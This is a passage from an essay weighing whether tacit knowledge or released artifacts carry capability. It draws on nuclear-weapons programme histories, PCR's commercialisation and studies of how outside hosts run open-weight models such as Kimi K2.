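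The table also shows that the Soviet Union, which had only documents, finished a year sooner than Britain, which had documents and veterans. Stalin gave his project enormous priority, while other British government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff to the British project. The comparison suggests that resources affected the timetable more than personal contact did, but it does not show that veterans are useless.

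How the staff spent their time is better evidence than the totals. The British veterans knew what a finished component should be like but still had to learn how to make it. Khariton's remark about repeating the calculations is harder to interpret. A careful team might repeat them because the description was insufficient, or because it did not want to risk its future by relying on a stolen document.

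MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that, when they wrote in 1995, the first tests of all the overseas programmes seemed to have succeeded, which counts against their argument. If the work depended heavily on judgement that only veterans could pass on, some countries without veterans should have failed at the first attempt.

The American weapons laboratory at Livermore did fail at first, although its cleared staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written down. The government founded Livermore in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Its first two tests, in 1953, produced explosions so weak that one of them left the supporting tower standing. Its first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, released less than a tenth of the expected energy, and it had no success until March 1955.

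Livermore was deliberately trying something new rather than copying Los Alamos, so its failures are poor evidence that copying is hard. Those failures and the successful first tests abroad together suggest that a cautious team can repeat an established design without its makers' help, though slowly, but that a team departing from the design needs judgement it cannot get by reading. If the same holds for released models, training a comparable model from the published materials would be much easier than training a better one.

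The step from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb also went faster than the thesis might suggest. Three of the four later countries took less time over it than the United States had. The designers were also more confident that explicit knowledge was adequate for the part of the weapon that this step adds. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first bomb than for later ones. But each country already had a laboratory full of people who had built and tested an atomic bomb, so the second step may have been faster because of the skill they had gained from the first.

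### Plans and equipment without the people

Later programmes had access to much better documents and machines than the Soviet Union had in 1945. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that it had tested successfully. Pakistan still needed several years to master part of the design. One official compared it to a cookbook, which does not guarantee a cake at the first attempt. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, adds that China reportedly also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs. If so, a wait for material, the usual explanation for such delays, would not explain this one. But this account rests on news reports and unnamed officials, and nobody outside Pakistan knows how hard its engineers were trying in any given year.

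Iraq's programme is better documented because international inspectors dismantled it after the 1991 Gulf War. It had begun in the mid-1970s with plenty of money and many trained scientists. Its staff searched the open literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs, and bought specialised manufacturing and measuring equipment from companies in several Western countries. Much of this equipment did jobs that people at Los Alamos had done by hand. By 1991 Iraq had produced at least five designs, each better than the last, but none was ready to build.

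MacKenzie and Spinardi blame the slow progress of Iraq's nuclear programme on a shortage of skilled staff, and conclude that people still need tacit knowledge to use equipment that has supposedly made it unnecessary. But Israel also set the programme back in 1981 by bombing the reactor that may have been Iraq's intended source of plutonium, leaving Iraq with the harder task of enriching uranium. A war later ended the programme. Iraq's spending did not produce a bomb in about fifteen years, but the case doesn't show how much of the delay came from missing skill.

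Documents can even slow their recipients down. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan stole plans for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge from the European company Urenco. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, points out that Urenco had already given up on this design. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they omitted the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan dropped its own plan for a simpler machine to follow the stolen design. Montgomery cites an estimate from Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that the resulting machine took six years to develop, while countries that developed simpler ones by themselves took two years on average.

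This comparison supports both sides. Pakistan lost time because it had the designers' drawings but not the designers. The countries that needed only two years also lacked the designers, but they chose a machine they could learn to build by trial and error. Kemp examined centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that even developing countries may now have the technical ability to make nuclear weapons. A recipient of a very large open-weight model could make Pakistan's mistake by struggling with a system designed for somebody else's staff and machines when a smaller one would have met its needs.

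Iran also learned by trial and error. Many of its early centrifuges destroyed themselves, and the engineers, who at first had no idea why, eventually traced the fault to how technicians handled the parts during assembly. Any experienced centrifuge builder could presumably have told them this. Carrigan estimates that Iran lost a number of machines and probably some weeks by working it out alone, which seems minor for a national programme.

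Carrigan also found that countries with successful programmes almost never recruited foreign weapons scientists. They sent their own people abroad early on, usually to civilian nuclear laboratories, and then brought them home. South Africa sent five future laboratory heads to Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. These people learned beside experienced colleagues, as Collins would expect, but mostly on peaceful projects. The skills for a secret programme can therefore come from a neighbouring field that is not secret. This weakens the thesis that a country must have contact with an earlier weapons programme, but it does not show that personal contact is unnecessary.

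Dennis calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. A programme without it will fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. The histories support that claim better than any stronger one.

### What it would take to uninvent the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi set three conditions for calling nuclear weapons uninvented. People must stop designing and making them. The pause must last long enough for the experienced people to die or forget, which MacKenzie and Spinardi put at about two generations. And nobody can train successors in the meantime. After that, a country could still build a bomb, but not just by copying the surviving diagrams and weapons. It would have to repeat much of the original process of invention.

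"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" qualifies its claim that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. A later generation would still know that the bomb is possible, which is valuable in itself. The Soviet government put only a modest research effort into atomic weapons before 1945, but made them a top priority after Hiroshima. Britain's first test similarly helped persuade the French that a country other than a superpower could build a bomb. Later programmes also knew which approaches had worked, so they did not have to pursue several at once.

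The second reservation is that some of the skills would survive elsewhere. Nuclear power stations, conventional arms makers and some civilian industries employ people with related skills. These people would not know how to design a bomb, but they would have less to learn than the staff of Los Alamos did in 1943.

The last reservation is that a group that wanted only one crude weapon might take short cuts. Every well-documented programme treated its first bomb as a step towards a more sophisticated arsenal, and spent freely on design because the nuclear material cost far more. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that making a crude weapon with such short cuts would be fairly easy, but later put his name to a more cautious assessment. Mackenzie and Spinardi say in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article they wrote that summer, that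 South Africa's programme took such short cuts to some extent.

These large concessions leave uninvention as a delay that a determined government could overcome, and MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction in a machine. They still think the delay would be useful. If a disarmed country had to rebuild its weapons slowly and with a large staff, inspectors and intelligence agencies would have time to notice. Because forgetting would only delay rearmament, they think governments would also have to control the nuclear materials and become convinced that they were safer without the bomb.

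Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, turns this into a programme for dismantling everything that sustains a nuclear arsenal. The programme would let tacit knowledge erode, break up the institutions and supplies of material, and change what people think nuclear weapons are for. Forgetting would then be part of a political process rather than a result of designers growing old.

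### Fogbank, a small uninvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that knowledge was more likely to be lost by accident than deliberately. Laboratories that no longer test or design weapons still have to maintain the old ones and replace parts as they wear out, but fewer and fewer of their staff will have seen a design through to a full test.

Something similar happened within a few years, though in manufacturing rather than design. In the 1980s, American factories had made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for one type of warhead. When the government decided to refurbish those warheads, nobody could make Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the problem in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report on the refurbishment programme. The agency in charge had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew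 it had retired or left, according to a passage quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*.

Engineers had a tentative process by March 2007, but the material had problems in the final tests. An emergency effort that autumn also failed. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, they found a workable method a year later, after spending another $69 million, and the navy received its first refurbished warhead nearly a decade after the programme began.

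The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which campaigns for disarmament, disputed that Fogbank showed a decline in technical expertise. It read the GAO report as an account of very bad management, in which officials knew that making Fogbank was one of their greatest risks but failed to plan for it. The two explanations are compatible, since keeping few records and letting every expert leave is bad management. But the case is poor evidence that some knowledge cannot be written down, because nobody had tried very hard to write it down. Fuller records might have prevented the episode, or might have left out the step that mattered, and the published facts do not show which.

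The government that had lost the Fogbank process recovered it in a few years, with a superpower's money and laboratories and old records to search. This was a much smaller task than recovering a whole weapon after two generations. Los Alamos still takes the danger of losing knowledge seriously, and gave an issue of its magazine to how it preserves, protects and shares knowledge, including changes to how its staff learn about weapons (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026).

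### Lost, or changed into something else

In a 2007 reply to the uninvention thesis, Sims argued that knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread across many trades, and that people transform it more often than they lose it. MacKenzie and Spinardi's own evidence supports the first claim. They focus mostly on designers, but they also often mention machinists, metallurgists, explosives specialists and electronics engineers. In Britain, the women who assembled the electrical circuits had to practise and perfect newly invented techniques.

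Some of this skill seems unrelated to weapons. Dennis notes that American physicists of the 1930s had often grown up with amateur radio, so they came to the bomb project already able to solder, find faults in electronics and read a circuit diagram.

If the knowledge is this widely spread, no single group of retirements can destroy it, and much of it will survive in ordinary industry. The same spread prevents any one group from passing on all of it. Even more than twenty British veterans left gaps, because each had seen only part of the work. Similarly, one researcher who leaves an AI company takes away a small share of what the original team knew, and a rival who wants the rest may have to hire people from several different roles.

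The second half of the reply is harder to assess. After testing ended, the American laboratories set out to certify old weapons through simulation and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and a new generation has learned to work this way. This could be called a transformation, since the laboratories still have experts whom the government trusts. MacKenzie and Spinardi would probably answer that trust is not the same as skill. During the pause in testing that began in 1958, confidence in the codes rose until a test showed that it was partly misplaced. Without tests, people could lose an important part of the old judgement and not find out.

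### Three newcomers at Livermore

MacKenzie and Spinardi had to infer the role of tacit knowledge from programmes that differed in many ways. Livermore had tried something closer to a controlled experiment thirty years earlier. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* quotes the declassified report, which says the purpose was to see whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could design a credible weapon from unclassified sources. Officials called it the Nth Country Experiment because they did not know which country, or how many, would get the bomb next.

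The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified government documents, describes how it worked. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory gave the task to David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but no classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a committee member's raised eyebrow or surprised look might unintentionally tell them they were on the right track.

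The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. The physicists finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of effort. They had picked the harder of the two known types of bomb, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two Livermore reviewers called this a natural choice for a scientist, but said the government of a small country might prefer quick results.

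It is still uncertain whether the bomb would have worked, because the government has blacked out most of the technical evaluation. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) reads what remains and is sceptical. The reviewers recalculated two of the newcomers' figures with Livermore's codes and got different answers. They also thought the newcomers' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. The most encouraging verdict Wellerstein could find came from James Frank, a senior Livermore designer. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank had told him the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

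Documents released since then strengthen the case for success a little, because the three designers are no longer the only people on record as believing their bomb would work. In a briefing after the experiment, Frank said officially that it had succeeded, and a State Department notice of 1967 called the design workable. Neither statement is an independent test, since Frank had edited the project's report and the State Department was inviting people to hear about it.

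The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that people can acquire such knowledge *only* through contact with those who have it. Three outsiders got at least most of the way to a design by reading and calculating, without speaking to a weapons designer. They acknowledged that, unlike the physicists of 1943, they knew a bomb was possible and had twenty more years of published research in related fields to read. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. He did not think stolen blueprints would have been enough either, because "the transfer of knowledge and understanding is much more difficult".

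The experimenters also never built the bomb. They believed that their design was credible without a test, but the experienced designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed had learned to distrust that kind of confidence. The project's report assumed that the imaginary country would also have explosives plants, fabrication shops, and a plutonium works with several hundred employees, the kinds of facilities where the Soviet and British teams had met most of their difficulties.

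## The case that released artifacts carry the capability

The laser builders and most of the later bomb programmes worked from descriptions, whereas someone who downloads a model gets the model itself. People who think that a release transfers the capability start from this difference.

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models too early. They wrote that businesses, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly states that open weights let people with fewer resources "replicate, study, and build upon existing systems". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) goes further and states that open weights also distribute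 the capacity to develop AI.

Some signatories have a commercial interest in this. Nvidia, for one, sells the processors on which people run downloaded models. But people who worry about open weights describe them in much the same way. That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, wrote that harmless open-weight models cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which opposes releasing the weights of the most capable models, lists what a stranger can do with a download without the developer's help or knowledge: retrain it, shrink it to run more cheaply, combine it with other models, build it into an agent and pass on the result.

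Advocates want a release to sound valuable and critics want it to sound dangerous, so both have a reason to assume that the capability comes with the files. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and their arguments have to be judged on their merits.

### The file is the finished product

In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who directs a research centre at the RAND Corporation, explained why a thief would want a model's weights. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing and data, skilled people and many technical improvements. He cited estimates that the computing alone cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. The weights are the product of that spending, so whoever has them can skip it. Running the model cost less than half a cent per thousand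 tokens (words or pieces of words) at the time. A thief might still have to find out the model's exact architecture and would need some understanding of machine learning, but Nevo called these "fairly small potatoes". Using a published model is easier than using a stolen one, because the developer normally publishes the architecture too.

The argument depends on the weights being a list of numbers, which a computer can copy without error. The recipient can check the copy by comparing its checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, with the original's. The same arithmetic on the same numbers gives the same result for anyone, so the file carries whatever the model learned, including the effects of choices that the original team never noticed making. A downloader cannot make a mistake inside the weights like that of a laser builder who got no beam because a wire was too long.

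In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report that Nevo co-wrote, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) agree that a weight file gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability". They contrast weights with what they call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards answers that people prefer. A rival that learned the technique before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model it trained afterwards. Weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the ability to use one model and the ability to build the next as different assets.

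The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same distinction in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten. In 2016, he and others objected to OpenAI's plan to be open because they expected AI to consist of algorithms that could simply leak. If it had, anyone with an open model could have become a frontier laboratory. He writes that people can now use such a model "but not improve upon it".

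Fine-tuning can improve a model at a particular job, and a released model can also help to train a different one. In distillation, developers train one model on another's outputs, so the new model picks up some of the original's abilities without anybody explaining how the original was made. In the Anthropic statement, Amodei says that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. Developers who use distillation still have to do their own training run.

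The exact-copy argument is therefore very strong for recipients who only want to use a model. For those who want to adapt it, the copied weights are a good starting point, but they help only indirectly with rebuilding it. The companies behind the open letter seem to accept this limit in practice, because they also ask policymakers to widen access to computing and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, which would be a strange request if the weights were enough to build the next model.

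Even when a team only wants to run a model, the weights file is the only part that is an exact copy, and mistakes in the surrounding software or settings can still spoil the output. Nevo assumes that a competent team will easily avoid these mistakes, and evidence from outside hosts can test that assumption.

### Skill turns into tools

A recipient doesn't need the original team's skill if somebody has built that skill into a tool. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA, is an example of this black-boxing. A technician heats the DNA until its two strands separate, then cools it so that an enzyme can build a new partner for each strand. Each cycle can double the number of copies, so thirty cycles can turn one into about a billion.

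The idea behind the polymerase chain reaction (PCR) is simple, but it was hard to carry out. Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan (2006) trace its history in *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property*, a case study of PCR's invention and spread. Kary Mullis, a chemist at the Californian company Cetus, thought of it in April 1983. His first two experiments failed, and he saw signs of success only in December, after switching to an easier target. Cetus put five more people on the problem the following summer. They got reliable results in November 1984, and the company then assigned one of them full-time to perfecting the technique. Fore and colleagues examined whether Cetus had held back publication to protect its secrets, and concluded that most of the two-year delay came from the difficulty of making PCR work.

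Other laboratories had trouble too. Dennis writes that at first each relied on a single technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Yet Mullis complained that his colleagues' December 1985 paper, which he felt had robbed him of credit, told readers everything they needed to know.

Cetus and its partners then made most of the technician's skill unnecessary. Heat destroyed the original enzyme in every cycle, so somebody had to keep adding more. The replacement, from a hot-spring bacterium, survived the heating, so a machine could run all the cycles unattended. Such machines went on sale in November 1987, along with a kit of ready-made ingredients. In 1991, more than a thousand scientific papers cited the original publications.

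The new enzyme removed one of the golden-handed technicians' tasks and the machine took over others, so nobody had to write down what the technicians knew. Black-boxing challenges Collins more seriously than better documentation would, because it can work even when the skill cannot be put into words.

Something similar has happened in machine learning. Researchers used to derive by hand the formulas for adjusting a new network's weights. Training frameworks such as PyTorch now do this automatically, and other free libraries split a large model among many processors. Inference servers such as vLLM handle the difficult task of sharing a processor's memory efficiently among many users' requests. Model hubs, of which Hugging Face is the best known, store the weights with small files that make relational tacit knowledge explicit by recording the architecture and the expected input format. As a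 result, a few lines of code are often enough to load a model.

Collins had an answer to this in a study of home bread-making machines. In *The bread-making machine*, Collins and Ribeiro (2007) tested the claim by the management scholars Nonaka and Takeuchi that such a machine and its manual captured a master baker's tacit knowledge. They made bread with and without a machine, compared the actions involved, and concluded that the machine mimics only the mechanical side of a few of the baker's actions. It works because other people, whom a master baker would not need, supply the rest. They call the machine a "social prosthesis", meaning that it works only in a world that people have arranged to suit it.

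An inference server fits this description well. It can run a newly released model because programmers, some of them employed by the model's developer, have added support for the new architecture. The user gets good output without their skill, but somebody must still have it. Whether that matters depends on what the user wants. It doesn't matter to a household that just wants a loaf, but a household that wants to invent a new kind of bread needs more than the machine's manual. Dennis raises a similar doubt about Libya. A. Q. Khan apparently promised the country a complete system for producing nuclear weapons, but it was unclear who there could have used one.

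Black boxes also work only under the conditions their makers foresaw. For *The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique*, Jordan and Lynch (1998) interviewed scientists, managers, technicians and forensic workers about PCR. They found that it had become a dependable industrial routine in some places but was still a "highly flexible and often problematic procedure" in others, and that local circumstances could undo the standardisation.

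Users may not notice when they have left the safe conditions. *Quantification Revisited*, a 2026 paper, describes this problem in quantitative PCR, which estimates how much DNA a sample contained from the number of cycles needed to reach a given amount. If each cycle multiplies the DNA by 1 + E, where E is the efficiency of the reaction, and the amount after n cycles is N, then the starting amount is

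N₀ = N / (1 + E)ⁿ.

Perfect doubling means E = 1. If a laboratory assumes this when the true efficiency is 0.9, then after 30 cycles it will underestimate the starting amount by a factor of (2/1.9)³⁰, or about 4.7. Most published studies still don't correct for efficiency. The paper attributes this partly to the extra work and partly to researchers using commercial kits and software with little understanding of how they work. The software still gives them a precise-looking number. A language model with a wrong setting can mislead its user in the same way, because it may still produce fluent text.

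Black-boxing thus supports use and the more routine kinds of adaptation. It also helps with rebuilding, but mainly when the new model resembles earlier ones. Even a frontier team's own tools can be inadequate for a new model, as when Moonshot's engineers reworked their training framework.

The later history of PCR shows a similar division between using a technology and developing it. A laboratory that wanted to copy DNA needed only the machine and the kit. When the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche bought the rights for $300 million in 1991, intending to develop the technology further, most of Cetus's PCR staff took jobs there. They may have just followed their work to its new owner, so the move doesn't prove that Roche would have failed without them.

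### Mistakes are cheap

A recipient who lacks the makers' skill can try to relearn it by experiment. How long this takes depends on the number of trials and the length of each one. Suppose one unstated setting is wrong and there are 20 plausible values. Testing them one after another takes under two hours if each trial lasts five minutes, but 20 months if each lasts a month. Running all 20 month-long trials at once would take only a month but require 20 times as many processors.

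Much software work is at the fast end of this range. The Glasgow physicists needed three weeks to try 20 ways of hanging a sapphire crystal, and an American weapons designer might see only a few nuclear tests in ten years. An engineer setting up an inference server can try 20 configurations in a morning. A failed attempt destroys nothing, unlike the failures that wrecked Iran's early centrifuges, and a program can run more trials overnight. The missing knowledge may therefore not stay scarce for long, even if nobody writes it down.

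This works only if the recipient can recognise success. That is fairly easy when they use the model as released, because the developer usually publishes test scores and often runs a service whose output the recipient can compare with their own. It can be harder when they adapt the model. A hospital might retrain a model in an afternoon and then spend months checking its diagnoses against real cases, and choosing the right cases takes medical skill that does not come with the weights.

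When a team rebuilds a model, each trial may be slow. Casper and colleagues describe a filter for removing dangerous documents from training data that took less than 1 per cent of the computing later used to train the model. But a team often cannot tell whether a filter has worked until it has trained a model on the result. The same is true of many decisions about data. Published costs can omit these trials. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported for the final training run of its V3 model left out all the earlier experiments.

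Engineers avoid part of the problem by testing their choices on small models first. They also use scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's error will fall as the model and its training data grow. A fault that shows up in a small model takes little compute to find and fix. But extending this argument to the largest models assumes that the important faults also show up in small ones, which engineers can check only through experience of large training runs.

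### Knowing that it can be done

The first team to attempt something has to find an approach that works, without knowing whether one exists. Suppose it has nine possible approaches, only one of them sound, and needs ten attempts either to get an approach working or to give up on it. If it tries them in random order, it will try five on average, which takes 50 attempts. A later team that knows the right approach needs ten. In general, with k approaches and m attempts at each, this knowledge reduces the expected number of attempts from m(k + 1)/2 to m.

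In the example, the later team avoids four-fifths of the search. It still needs the other ten attempts to get a known method to work. Collins's laser builders were struggling with the same problem when they telephoned each other. So the argument can be right about most of the search without settling the dispute about tacit knowledge.

Some of the most valuable ideas in AI spread easily. Experts at a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in May 2025 thought the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, was simple enough to leak through an overheard telephone call. Competitors can also learn from finished products. Once someone releases a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, others can see that the approach works and try to copy it. But a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign in the model, a complete training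 system can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and some insights exist only in researchers' heads.

The RAND report also says that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. A recipient can buy or collect the first two. "Engineering talent" may mean just good programmers, or people who have trained a large model before. Collins and his opponents disagree about which of these is needed, so the statement fits either view.

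Imitation also becomes cheaper with time. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, starts from the observation that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated it. Computing is one part of that cost, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the amount needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a team that waits two years needs about an eighth of the computing.

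This is good evidence that others can eventually build a comparable model, but much weaker evidence that they can build a better one, since the leaders will have used the same two years to move ahead. Falling costs also don't show how the know-how spread. Sytsma attributes the fall to better hardware, more efficient algorithms and the spread of knowledge, and knowledge can spread through papers and code or through engineers changing jobs.

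### What each view predicts

The history of particle accelerators offers evidence for both sides. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, an early type of accelerator, but Dennis reports that other laboratories often could not build one without help from one of Lawrence's students. The physicist Merle Tuve brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his own would work. Today a company can buy an accelerator for making computer chips and train its staff to operate it. Machine learning may be following the same path, with some tasks already possible using ready-made tools and others still requiring help from people trained where the methods were developed.

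| Evidence | If the skill stays with people | If the artifacts carry the capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Running released weights** | Outside hosts do worse than the makers even with the right files, and improve after talking to them | Outside hosts match the makers, and a published fix closes any gap |
| **Reproducing a published result** | Strangers often fail until the authors answer questions; experience in the field helps more than extra documents | Strangers and AI agents usually succeed; where they fail, a missing file or setting is enough to put it right |
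| **Training from a public recipe** | New teams run into failures that the recipe describes, because they don't recognise them in their own run | New teams avoid those failures and need fewer attempts than the first team |
| **Movement of staff** | Laboratories catch up after hiring or working with people from the original team, and others lag behind | Laboratories with similar resources catch up at similar speeds, whoever they hire |

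The most informative cases for deciding between the two views are recipients with enough money and computing but no contact with the makers. A team with too few processors would fail whichever view is right, and so might a team whose source withheld a crucial setting. A success is hard to interpret if some of the team used to work for the original laboratory, since they could have brought the skill with them.

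## Running released weights as well as the team that made them

An outside host is a company that runs a downloaded model on its own processors and charges for access. If it gets worse results than the makers from the same weights, the cause must be in the hardware, software or settings used to run them. Several groups compared hosts in 2025 and 2026 and found that some did much worse than others. In several cases, engineers found the cause.

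### From the file to an answer

A host first has to fit the weights into memory. According to the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. The host has to load all 1 trillion, because different tokens use different parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). A server with eight processors of 141 GB each has 1,128 GB, which leaves 128 GB for everything else. Much of that goes to the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each conversation so the model doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. If a long conversation needs 4 GB of cache, for example, the server can handle at most 32 of them at once.

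The host can save memory by limiting the length of conversations or by quantization (storing numbers less precisely). At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K2's weights would take up 500 GB. But rounding the weights changes them, so the host no longer has an exact copy unless the makers released the model in that form. A larger model may need many servers. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Kimi K3's makers recommend at least 64 processors. This part of the job is explicit knowledge, since anyone can calculate the memory needed from the model's published size.

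Splitting a model among processors also affects the arithmetic. Each processor calculates part of a sum, and the software adds the parts together, rounding as it goes. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but two possible next tokens can have such similar scores that a tiny difference decides between them. The model then builds the rest of its answer on a different token, so two hosts with identical weights may get different text.

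The user's message needs preparation too. A tokenizer splits it into tokens and may add a special token at the start. The model receives the conversation as one sequence of tokens, so a chat template inserts markers to separate the user's messages from the model's. The last marker opens the model's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

The model then gives every possible next token a score, z, and the software uses its sampling settings to pick one. At a temperature of T, token i has the probability

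pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

so a low temperature favours the tokens with the highest scores, and a high temperature gives the others more of a chance. Another setting, top-p, rules out the least likely tokens.

Hosts also limit the length of an answer. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, varied only this limit while testing Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 1,319 school maths problems. The model got 0.08% of them right with a limit of 8 tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. At 256 tokens the software cut off 59.2% of the answers, but this problem is harder to notice than the one at 8 tokens because 51.55% is a believable score for a mediocre model.

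Agents also need a tool-call parser. To search the web or run a program, a model writes a request in a fixed format, which the parser turns into a command for other software. The tool doesn't run if the parser can't read the request.

### What a hidden default can do

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how much the choice of inference software affects a model's results. They ran five open-weight models on a widely used reference library and on five other programs, keeping the weights, prompts, requested settings and hardware the same. The largest gap was for a small DeepSeek model, which got 78.47% of maths problems right on the reference library but 61.87% on Ollama.

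Two of Ollama's defaults were largely responsible. It added a start token to prompts that the researchers had already formatted, even though they had set it to leave the text alone. Removing the token raised the score by 7.35 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. For instance, dividing a used token's score of 20 by 1.1 gives 18.2, which puts it below an unused token with a score of 19. This harms performance on maths problems, where the model has to repeat the same numbers. In a separate test, turning off the penalty raised the score by 11.67 points.

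Aligning the defaults did not remove every difference. Many programs save time by reusing earlier calculations when two prompts begin the same way. Turning this off in Ollama raised the DeepSeek model's score on a science test by 3.54 points, or seven questions out of 198. These effects did not consistently favour any program, and engineers can't remove them all without making the software much slower.

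But different text isn't necessarily worse. Verma changed only the code for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, and got different text for 39% to 55% of prompts. Yet in the tests by Pape and colleagues, the maths scores of one larger model, Qwen3 30B, varied by only 0.09 points across the six programs.

Researchers often don't say which program they used to run a model. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 conference papers whose authors had run open-weight models themselves but offered no code. Only 36% of these papers named the inference software. This looks like what Collins called mismatched salience, since the researchers could easily have named the program but presumably didn't think it mattered.

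### Moonshot checks its hosts

After users complained about Kimi K2's tool calls, Moonshot published a test for hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends a host 4,000 requests and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. It measures whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests. Let P be the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and R the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. The similarity score is then

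F₁ = 2PR / (P + R).

The model's choices are partly random, so even Moonshot's service doesn't score 100% against itself. For the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 it averaged 84%, and Moonshot treated anything above 80% as acceptable. The test also measures how many of the tool calls have the correct format. These are some of the results for that version from 15 November 2025:

| Host or software | Similarity to Moonshot's service | Calls in the correct format |
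|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 84% on average | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 100% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |
| vLLM | At least 80% | 76.0% |
| SGLang | At least 80% | 73.1% |
| Together | At least 80% | 72.0% |

Four outside hosts, including Fireworks, matched Moonshot on both measures. Four others formatted between 72% and 73% of their calls correctly, close to the results for the free programs vLLM and SGLang, and may have been running one of those programs without modification. Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it benefits if other hosts look unreliable, but it published half of the test requests, which hosts can run themselves.

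vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* is an engineer's account of tracking down the faults. In the first run, vLLM produced only 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. The engineer then formatted the prompts separately instead of leaving it to vLLM, and most of the failures disappeared. This narrowed the search to the way vLLM was using Kimi's chat template.

One option in the template adds the marker that opens the model's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the options that a template's code explicitly declares. Kimi's code did not declare this one, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. vLLM also converted empty messages into a more complicated data structure, which the template then printed into the prompt as stray code.

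The engineer also noticed that vLLM's parser rejected some calls because the model had labelled them in the wrong format. Moonshot's engineers explained that the model was imitating badly formatted labels from earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service avoided the problem by correcting those labels before passing the conversation to the model. Someone who had only downloaded the weights would not have had this step, or a reason to suspect it existed.

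After Moonshot corrected the template file, vLLM's valid calls rose to 1,007, but 318 calls still failed. The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that were not available for the request. Moonshot's service prevented this with a program called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would begin such a call. So Moonshot's perfect score came partly from software that wasn't in the release. When the account was written, Moonshot was working with vLLM's developers to add it.

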